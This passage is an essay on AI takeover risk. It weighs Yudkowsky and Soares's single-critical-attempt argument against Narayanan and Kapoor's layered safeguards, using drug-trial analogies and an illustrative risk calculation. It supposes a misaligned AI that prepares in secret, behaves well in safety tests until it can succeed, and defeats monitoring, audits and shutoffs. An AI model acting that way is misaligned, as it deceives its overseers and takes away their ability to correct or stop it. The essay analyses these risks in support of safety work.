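Yudkowsky and Soares describe this in their book as a gap between "before" and "after". Before an AI is strong enough to overpower people, researchers can study it and correct their mistakes. Afterward, their methods have to work on a system that nobody could safely test them on. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test thoroughly on the ground but can't reach once it is in space.

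Drug developers face a similar gap when they move from animals to people. TGN1412 seemed safe in monkeys and then nearly killed six men. An AI's good behavior in a safety test is a surrogate endpoint, like HDL cholesterol or blood sugar. It is useful only if it predicts how the AI will behave when it has real power, and researchers can't confirm that directly without giving the AI some of that power.

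Anyone who thinks that ignorance makes first attempts fail should therefore expect people's first attempt at alignment to fail as well. The hopeful argument already assumes this, since it begins with a misaligned AI. It then relies on the AI failing too. Using the drug success rate for both sides, the chance that alignment fails and the AI's first plan succeeds is:

0.933 × 0.067 ≈ 6.3%

This calculation shows that the same ignorance that would protect people from a misaligned AI would also make them likely to build one. It isn't a forecast, since 6.7% isn't a real estimate for either side. If people took the same risk independently with ten generations of AI, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 48%.

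People can study weaker models openly for years, share what they learn, look inside the systems and decide when to switch a new model on. A misaligned AI would have to do much of its preparation in secret, and one discovered failure might end its chances. But people would have to keep succeeding with every new model, while the AI might need to succeed only once.

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute that everything must depend on a single critical test. They recommend several layers of protection, including audits, monitoring, limits on what an AI can reach, and automatic shutoffs. No layer has to be perfect if the others can catch what it misses. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a sufficiently capable AI could defeat all the layers together. How much the layers help depends on whether they fail for different reasons, which people can investigate before they build the most dangerous systems.

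Drug trials also show how to limit the harm from a failed first attempt. A longer wait between volunteers in London would probably have spared most of the six men given TGN1412, even though it wouldn't have made the drug safe. AI developers can similarly start with a few copies of a new model and give them little access to the outside world. This works best when harm appears quickly, as it did in that trial. It would offer much less protection against an AI that behaved well until it had a better chance of succeeding.
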